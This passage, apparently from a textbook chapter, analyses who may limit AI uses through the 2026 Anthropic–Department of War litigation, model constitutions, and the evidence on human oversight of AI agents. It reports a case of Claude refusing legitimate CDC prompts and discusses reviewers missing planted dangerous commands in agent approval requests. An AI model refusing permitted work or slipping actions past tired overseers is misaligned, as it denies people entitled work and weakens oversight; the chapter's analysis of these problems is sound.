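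The dilemma that a technology's harms are hard to foresee early and its course is hard to change later does not always hold, and it can serve as an excuse. Public-health scientists warned about lead in petrol in the 1920s, when it was new, but the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021, so a lack of knowledge does not fully explain the delay. Changing course later can also be easier than it looks. A data centre that a company built for training can run existing models for hospitals instead, so the investment commits the company more to using a lot of computing power than to any particular use of it.

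Collingridge advised expecting mistakes and favouring decisions that are easy to correct. For the city, that might mean a one-year contract, a few caseworkers who keep checking claims by hand, and a budget that doesn't count on the savings. An AI company could promise investors less, so that a six-month delay would not threaten its survival. Both would pay for these precautions every year, even if they never needed them, and the company would be at a disadvantage if its rivals didn't do the same. A government could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same precautions of every company.

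## Who may set limits on what AI is used for

A government can bind every AI company by law, but when it buys AI, it has to deal with limits that companies put on their products. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over two such limits in two courts, and each side won once.

### Four ways to limit a use

A developer can use its contract to limit what customers do with its AI. For example, the vendor of a fraud detection tool might forbid a city to stop a benefit payment because of a score alone. If the city does so anyway, the vendor can sue or end the contract, but only if it finds out, and it usually can't see what happens in a benefits office. The contract also binds only the customers who signed it.

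The developer can also train the model to refuse. A trained refusal takes effect at the moment of the request, even if no one is monitoring, and a customer can't remove it as they might a contract clause. But it can block legitimate requests, because the model often lacks information about who is asking and why. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

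Customers set limits by choosing a supplier and then choosing the settings. The city can always be more cautious than the developer, because it can set the threshold at 90 or leave a function switched off. To be less cautious, it has to find a developer that will allow it, which is easier when there are ten suppliers than when there are two.

A legislature can bind all AI companies, including those that would never have agreed to limits. But laws take longer to make than other limits, and someone has to enforce them.

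Limits that only forbid things don't conflict, because the city can obey the strictest. A conflict arises when one party requires, or claims a right to, something another forbids. Suppose a new law requires the city to suspend suspicious payments within 24 hours, but caseworkers can't read the files that fast, and the vendor's contract forbids suspending payments based only on the model's score. The city can break the contract, break the law or change supplier. If the vendor has trained the model to follow this restriction, the city can't choose to break the contract.

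### Anthropic and the Department of War

The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's terms prohibited two such uses. Judge Rita Lin recounts most of the dispute in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides disagree with little of her account.

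American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work, under looser terms than ordinary customers get. It could use them to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas writes that lethal autonomous warfare could mean Claude, on its own, classifying an object as a military target, deciding that the conditions for an attack are met, and launching the weapon.

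At first these limits caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

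Two episodes during the talks made the department suspicious. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the department's software vendors. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record doesn't show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

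On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to the military, and the second that the military couldn't do without it. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

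The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the department. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and the department began removing Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

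### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the statutes to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Both statutes let the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk", but they define the risk differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
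| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Ruling | Lin, 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026: designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin held that Congress wrote section 3252 to address covert acts and hacks, not a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Once a model runs on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one entirely, and the department and its contractors test it before use. Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given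 it no chance to respond beforehand, and had never shown that it considered milder measures. She left the department free to buy AI from any supplier.

Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under section 4713. They read "manipulate" as not implying a bad motive, so the statute covers what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the reason. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and Katsas counted that as manipulation. RedState quotes him calling the manipulation a "certainty" rather than a risk, though he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". He didn't have to reject Lin's reading of the other statute, since its terms "adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more clearly than "manipulate" does.

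Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean something subversive or deceptive because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". Lawyers often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it, so a park's ban on "cars, lorries or other vehicles" probably doesn't cover prams. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she also warned that a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats.

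Henderson's reading seems better, partly because the majority's reasoning has a gap. The two disputed limits were contract terms, and Lin took it as undisputed that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the department's models. Yet Katsas's idea of manipulation depends on training. He connected the contract terms to training by reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which is a prediction about future models. The prediction has some basis, because a test may miss a refusal that only some rare combat situation would trigger. But it applies to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

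National Law Review points out that the ruling could reach widely, because a company that rents out software can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, and so might "deny" the government access. The Secretary still has to find in writing that an exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available. The majority accepted that finding because a complete break would avoid a slow and expensive review of Claude's uses one system at a time. The same reason would be available in most disputes with a large supplier.

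The two courts disagreed about free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints Katsas's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, yet the department had kept giving it work and acted only when the contract talks failed. Lin pointed to the memo in which Michael justified the designation and complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The dates don't show whether the department was reacting to the refusal or to the publicity, because Amodei refused the term and publicised his refusal in the same statement. The memo supports Lin's view, since a buyer worried only about whether software will work has little reason to mention the press. Katsas's view is supported by Hegseth's ultimatum two days before that statement, in which he tied the designation to the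 contract term. Both motives were probably present. The legal question is whether the government would have done the same to a company that refused quietly, and there was no such company to compare.

The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force for now, despite Anthropic's win in California (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Lin's ruling there does block Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all ties (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the section 4713 case. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, and Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed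 rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

### Swapping the parties

The courts had to decide what two statutes allow, which is a separate question from who ought to set the limits. People tend to answer the second question according to their opinion of Anthropic or of the Trump administration. One way to test an argument is to swap the roles and see whether it is still convincing.

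Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes the case more calmly. The institute, which supported the government in court, argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the President and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. This argument has real force, because nobody elected Amodei and an officer in the middle of an operation shouldn't have to call a company for permission.

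But a supplier can hardly veto a use by refusing to sell if the buyer can go elsewhere, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Refusing comes closer to a veto when the customer has built its work around a single supplier. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reporting from March that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems and that the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran.

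Now suppose the state is cautious and the developer is permissive. An elected governor wants a model that refuses to score citizens by their political opinions, and the developer won't train one. The argument from elections again supports the government, so it is at least consistent. But it also supports the next governor, who wants the scores, because officials can't claim this authority only for the limits their critics like.

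Anthropic's supporters who defend a company's freedom to decline work it thinks is wrong must also accept that a permissive developer may decline to add the governor's safeguard. The governor would then have the same remedy Lin left to the department, which is to buy from another supplier. This freedom is easiest to defend when the customer knows the terms before buying and can leave. A vendor would have a much weaker claim if it announced in the third year of a contract that the city could no longer use its tool to find underpaid households. Anthropic's two limits had been in its terms with the department from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But the department wanted Claude for a new platform, and a customer may fairly ask for new terms when it buys something new.

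Freedom of contract protects buyers as well as sellers, so the department was entitled to stop buying from Anthropic. Hegseth's order that contractors cut all business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, went far beyond a customer's decision to stop buying. The government conceded that no statute authorised the order.

In making Anthropic's argument about outdated law, Amodei told the department that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A hypothetical example shows why "lawful" can be a weak limit. Suppose an agency may legally buy location records and read public posts, and an analyst needs two hours to turn them into a profile of one person. Profiling a million people would take a thousand analysts about a year, so legislators never thought to forbid it. If a model can write each profile for 5 cents, profiling all million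 costs $50,000. Every step is still legal, but the expense of mass profiling no longer protects people from it.

Hegseth's side can answer that Congress should deal with gaps in the law, and that a company's opinion of what the law should say isn't law. A permissive developer might also call the law outdated, arguing that a cautious state's ban on some product no longer makes sense, and sell the product anyway. That would be an offence, whereas a developer needs nobody's permission to sell less than the law allows. Selling less can still hurt people. A developer that disapproved of needle exchanges could forbid clinics to use its model to run one, even if the legislature firmly supported them. And a private limit protects the public only as long as other suppliers adopt it. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. A statute would have bound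 both companies, but Congress has not passed one to settle the question, and international talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced binding rules.

Both sides also appealed to reliability. Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't dependable enough to fire weapons by itself. Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models" shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail. The same system can make both kinds of error. If it examines 2,000 objects a day and makes each error once in 1,000 cases, it will wrongly identify two targets a day, which could kill bystanders, and wrongly refuse twice a day, when soldiers may be depending on it.

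How often each error happens is a technical question, which the developer can help answer because it knows how the model behaves in odd cases. The department can measure both rates in the tests it already runs before putting a model to use. Officials have the better claim to decide which error is worse, because that is a judgment about war. If a permissive developer insisted that its model was ready for weapons and a cautious army's testers disagreed, nobody would expect the army to defer. Concerns about reliability are therefore a reason to let either side refuse, rather than to give developers a special right. An AI weapon would then go into service only if both its maker and its user were prepared to rely on it. The drawback is that a country at war may have to do without a model it wants while it looks for another.

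### Who writes a model's standing instructions

Much of what a model will and won't do comes from a document that the developer writes and trains it to follow, rather than from contract terms that both sides can read before they sign. The D.C. Circuit gave some weight to Anthropic's version, which the company calls a constitution. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told the court that the constitution makes Claude follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and values such as privacy and political freedom.

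In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to trust Anthropic most, then the deployer, then the user. Claude may refuse even Anthropic if the company asks for something seriously unethical, but it may not lie or use sabotage to avoid being corrected or switched off. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a stricter order. OpenAI's own top-level rules come first, and nobody else can override them. The instructions of the deployer, whom OpenAI calls the "developer", come next, followed by the user's.

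In ordinary cases the two documents lead to much the same behaviour. Under both, a bank can limit its assistant to discussing mortgages, even when a customer asks for a recipe, but it cannot override the developer's rule against helping with biological weapons.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. For example, if a rule forbade closing complaints unread, an agent that could reduce the number of open complaints only that way would have to report failure.

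Anthropic and Microsoft differ most on the model's own judgment. Anthropic leaves Claude some room for conscientious refusal, while Microsoft puts human control first. This doesn't settle Hegseth's complaint, because "human control" doesn't specify which human. An officer at a keyboard, the Secretary of War and the Microsoft staff who write the rules may want different things. If the model must fail rather than break a rule, whoever writes the rule can still stop the officer. Microsoft's draft reduces the risk of a model acting on its own aims, but a limit set by Microsoft could frustrate the military just as much as one set by Anthropic.

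Outsiders can influence these texts, but the companies make the final decisions. Anthropic has taken comments from outside experts, and OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 2025 how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. Microsoft released its text before using it in training and plans a revision to guide development from 2027. This timing is better because critics can object before the text shapes a model, though Microsoft will decide which objections to accept.

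A large customer has more direct influence. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that wants military contracts has a reason to consider, before training a model to refuse something, whether the Secretary might call the refusal manipulation. Ordinary citizens lack that influence, but they can check a company's promises when it publishes them. Anyone with an account can send Claude a few hundred requests and compare its answers with the constitution. But Anthropic says the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Claude Gov, one specialised model, has only some of the commercial version's protections, and the public can't test it this way because only the government and its contractors can send it prompts.

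## Human oversight of a system in use

Human oversight is the supervision of a system in use by people whose job is to notice and correct its errors. Organisations rely on it to catch mistakes that a permitted system makes in ordinary cases, as when the invented city's fraud tool confuses two claimants with the same name. Contracts, laws and trained refusals are little help with such mistakes because they limit uses that somebody thought of in advance.

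### Approving, watching and setting bounds

Overseers' jobs differ mainly in when they act. An approver decides on each action before it takes effect, which engineers call having a "human in the loop". In the city, a caseworker would have to sign every suspension before the payment stopped. A monitor lets the system act and steps in if something looks wrong. For example, a supervisor might watch suspensions appear on a screen, able to cancel one or halt them all. Someone who sets bounds decides beforehand what the system may do and then leaves it alone. The head of department might let the tool withhold a payment for at most two days, and never from a household with a baby.

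A person who approves each action before the system takes it can prevent any harm she recognises, but the system can work no faster than she reads. A person who monitors the system as it runs can oversee a faster one, if harm develops slowly enough for her to interrupt it. Limits set in advance work at any speed but may fail when something happens that nobody foresaw.

Many people combine these methods. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the survey respondents, 69.2% said they follow an agent's work and interrupt or redirect it when necessary, and 52.3% check the result afterwards. Checking afterwards may be enough for actions that someone can undo, but not for irreversible ones such as a missile strike.

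### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. By 2014 it was central to talks at the United Nations. Most governments liked the phrase, but nobody had said exactly what it required.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions for such control. They noted that a person's presence is not enough, since an operator may just press a button by reflex when a light comes on. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that its behaviour would change if the reasons or facts did. The second, tracing, requires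 at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

A system can give good results while relying on the wrong feature. A well-known image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

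An arrangement can fail the tracking condition even when a person approves every attack. For example, a drone operator might have four seconds to press a button to approve a strike after the software marks a vehicle. If children were in the vehicle, her commander would have a decisive reason not to fire, but she would press the button anyway because her screen shows only the vehicle's outline.

It may also fail the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for those limits, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody in either group has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires.

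A weapon can also be under human control without anyone approving each shot. For example, a ship's captain might switch on an automatic missile defence only in empty waters, after seeing thorough tests and knowing that she will answer for the result. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance and in advance, but doubt that official procedures alone give commanders a good enough understanding of such weapons. Their view seems better, because a commander who misjudges a weapon can follow every step of a procedure and still send it to the wrong place.

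A bank's model recommends refusing a loan applicant, and a loan officer makes the final decision. The bank's legitimate reasons for refusing concern whether she can repay, so a tester can change one fact about her at a time and see whether the recommendation changes. If doubling her income makes no difference, but changing her postcode turns the refusal into an approval, the model is relying on where she lives rather than what she earns. The officer could correct this, but only if he notices it, and a bare score of 41 out of 100 won't help him notice.

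The tracing condition is easier for the bank to meet. The officer may know almost nothing about the model, as long as someone such as the head of credit risk understands it and accepts that applicants may blame her. She might never see an application, so a system can meet this condition even if nobody who understands it looks at individual cases.

Neither condition guarantees a good result. If a bank wants to turn away immigrants and builds a model that reliably does so, the bank is in control of its model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and give the example of a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war.

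### What an overseer needs

Meaningful human control is a property of a whole system, including its designers and managers. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- Causal power: she can change what the system does or what results from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none.
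- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and what would prevent it.
- Self-control: she can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take this away, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could pay attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

The powers a person needs to oversee an AI system depend on the job. A factory worker beside a robot may need a stop button within reach, while a member of a university's admissions committee may need only the right to disregard the software's advice.

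Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. An overseer who lacks one of them is a poor safeguard, and it is unfair to blame her for failures she could not have prevented. People in that position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

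The four conditions are useful because they call for different remedies. Suppose the loan officer may overrule any refusal, sees the model's reasons and has plenty of time, but his manager counts the loans that go bad and not the good applicants the officer turns away. More information won't help much, because the officer's interests conflict with the oversight he is meant to provide. He may read more carefully if he has to justify his decisions, but he may stop overruling the model if only overrulings require a written report.

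### What happened when researchers tested oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policy documents. Green concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to justify faulty algorithms. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

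In a broader 2024 review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, person or AI, working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either.

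Simple arithmetic helps to explain the losses. A model that is right about 90% of loans gets 100 out of 1,000 wrong. Say the officer overrules it 100 times, rightly in 40 cases and wrongly in 60. The bank ends up with

900 + 40 − 60 = 880

correct decisions, 20 fewer than the model would have made alone. In a yes-or-no decision, overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of it falls on real mistakes. That gets harder as models improve. If the model makes only 10 mistakes in 1,000, an officer who overrules it 100 times can correct 10 at most and will spoil at least 90 good decisions.

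Oversight can still be worthwhile because it has purposes besides improving average accuracy. An overseer who slightly lowers accuracy over a year but prevents one disaster may be well worth having. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, before today's models existed.

People can err by trusting a system too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for information oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when the system is reliable, because attending to other work is then rational. After a long period without problems, people may learn to be careless. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

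The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The researchers then trained models on the results to predict who would do well. The "generic" models took account of gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

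In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how often participants followed the advice. They were as likely to accept recommendations from the discriminatory generic model as from the fair one. Participants who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

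Participants often didn't follow the advice, though. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their result casts doubt on trying to fix oversight by making people more sceptical, because these participants ignored much of the advice and it still changed whom they discriminated against.

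A game about sums is very different from a real job interview, and real recruiters know more about their applicants. But a University of Washington experiment in the United States also found that overseers did not remove bias. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Their choices mirrored the bias in the recommendations.

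### Approving an AI agent's actions unread

An AI agent may ask its user for permission dozens of times in an afternoon, for instance to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests, though that figure alone doesn't prove they are careless.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

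The company published these figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also had little at stake, because they were not working on their own projects. Still, the test is better evidence than the approval rate, and the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect if people tire of answering.

Independent surveys have found similar results, though they rely on self-reports. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, recruited mainly through social media and a paid research platform. Of these, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The rate was similar among developers who said they carefully read most or all of the code an agent wrote (61%) and among the others (67%), and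 the difference could easily be due to chance.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without reading it, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because frequent users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey suggests that warning people about risks, though inexpensive and popular, is a weak safeguard by itself, but it can't show that awareness causes carelessness.

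In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of those who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% approve by default. One interviewee said that reviewing everything would defeat the purpose of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". About three quarters said they look harder at higher-stakes requests (to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges).

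A user can read an AI agent's request for approval and still not understand what it would allow. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a command to run a setup script may look ordinary, but approving it also authorises whatever the script contains, so a user who sees only the command doesn't know enough to decide whether to refuse it.

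The same weakness appears outside programming. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 people, some of whom asked an AI assistant for a cancellation letter and got a suspension letter instead. Of these people, 75.0% sent it. Many of the senders may have been content with a suspension by then, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel, even though they had the final say over the letter.

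As users gain experience, many stop approving each of an AI agent's actions and monitor it instead. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and The Decoder reports that the share rises with experience. Wu and colleagues cite usage records showing that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The shift to monitoring could be sensible if users notice the right moments to interrupt, but the records can't show whether they do.

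Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance, which might reduce the number of approvals needed, blocked less overreach than approving actions one at a time did. When offered the chance to set a standing rule, people usually chose to be asked instead, so they had to decide when they were busiest.

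### The arithmetic of review

Even an alert and well-informed reviewer needs time. If a welfare agency made 10,000 decisions a day with AI and employed three reviewers on eight-hour shifts, they would have about 8.6 seconds for each decision without taking any breaks, which is long enough to read a name and a score. The agency would need 125 reviewers to spend six minutes on every file.

It could also have its three reviewers read fewer files. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer spots 80% of mistakes with six minutes per file but only 5% with 8.6 seconds. Suppose also that one in ten of the 240 decisions with the most at stake is wrong, because these cases tend to involve complicated lives.

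| What they review | Time for each file | Wrong decisions in the pile | Wrong decisions they correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 8.6 seconds | 200 | 10 |
| 240 at random | 6 minutes | about 5 | about 4 |
| The 240 with most at stake | 6 minutes | 24 | about 19 |

Random sampling corrects the fewest mistakes, but it is the best way to learn how many there are. In 20 working days the reviewers would read 4,800 files and find mistakes in about 77 of them, or 1.6%, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 percentage points. The true rate is somewhat higher because they miss a fifth of the mistakes in the files they read. They may also discover what the mistakes have in common. If half the mistakes occur because the software misreads one large employer's payslips, fixing that fault would prevent 100 wrong decisions a day, about five times as many as the reviewers could correct by hand.

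Reviewing the high-stakes cases does the most direct good, but it leaves 176 wrong decisions unread. The results also depend on who picks the cases. If the model flags its low-confidence decisions for review, nobody will check its high-confidence errors. A plain rule, such as reading every decision that would leave a household without income, is safer because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The agency could use 200 of its reviews for such cases and keep 40 for a random sample.

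Asking reviewers to look at more cases can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard on a coding agent that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers 500. Suppose the agent attempts ten dangerous actions a day. The first guard refers four of them and one harmless action, and a fresh reviewer stops all four. The second guard refers all ten along with 490 harmless actions, and a tired reviewer who catches 5% of the dangerous ones stops an average of one every two days. This result depends on the first guard choosing well, so the operator would still need to check a random sample of the actions it lets through.

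### When oversight works

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that most of these people had no real chance to do the job. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine cites drivers who took over from automated cars heading into danger and child-welfare specialists who corrected an algorithm's bad advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked, so practice and explanations alone do not reliably solve the problem.

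Some forms of help look more promising. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows overseers actual errors the system has made, so that they learn to recognise them. They also discuss having people judge a case before they see the machine's answer, so that it doesn't influence how they read the file. The loan officer would write down his own decision before looking at the score, and reconsider only if the two disagreed. This takes longer, and people tend to like such systems less.

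Whether people decide on single actions or whole plans may matter as much as their diligence. The Claude Code users who approved 97% of requests for single actions rejected 39% of the agent's plans. This shows that the same users readily say no when they are asked rarely and about something they understand. It doesn't prove that they spot danger well, since they may simply have wanted something else. Wu and colleagues likewise found that developers who inspect a line-by-line comparison of old and new code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without reading them.

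Overseers also need motivation and their employer's support. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the four conditions to job design and suggests that people oversee better when they identify with the role and find the work meaningful. In follow-up interviews, participants in the Joint Research Centre's study said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to overrule a model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends training, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and clear rules on overruling, because a check by one person is not enough.

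An organisation can test whether its own oversight works. The welfare agency could slip 20 files with known mistakes into each week's pile and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 16, the agency has grounds for relying on them, and if they catch one, it needs more reviewers, fewer files or a different safeguard. The obstacle to testing is usually money, since an agency that bought AI to employ fewer caseworkers may not want to learn that careful review would take 125 of them.

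### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

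Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU legislators amended the Act that year and postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The law covers an overseer's power and knowledge fairly well. It covers the other two conditions less well, since it sets no minimum time for each decision and doesn't address whether overseers' pay depends on approving quickly. Under the law, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, but the evidence gives little reason to expect awareness to help much. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study followed a model just as readily after a warning that it might lead them to discriminate.

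Article 14 does not set a minimum share of mistakes that overseers must catch either. A provider could give an agency a clear screen and a working stop button, and the agency could then allow its reviewers 8.6 seconds per file. Whether the agency has complied will depend on how regulators and courts interpret "effectively". European data-protection authorities have already said that a token gesture by a person doesn't count as human involvement under the separate right not to face a solely automated decision. If regulators and courts read Article 14 the same way, tests with planted mistakes would be a natural way to show compliance.

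### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

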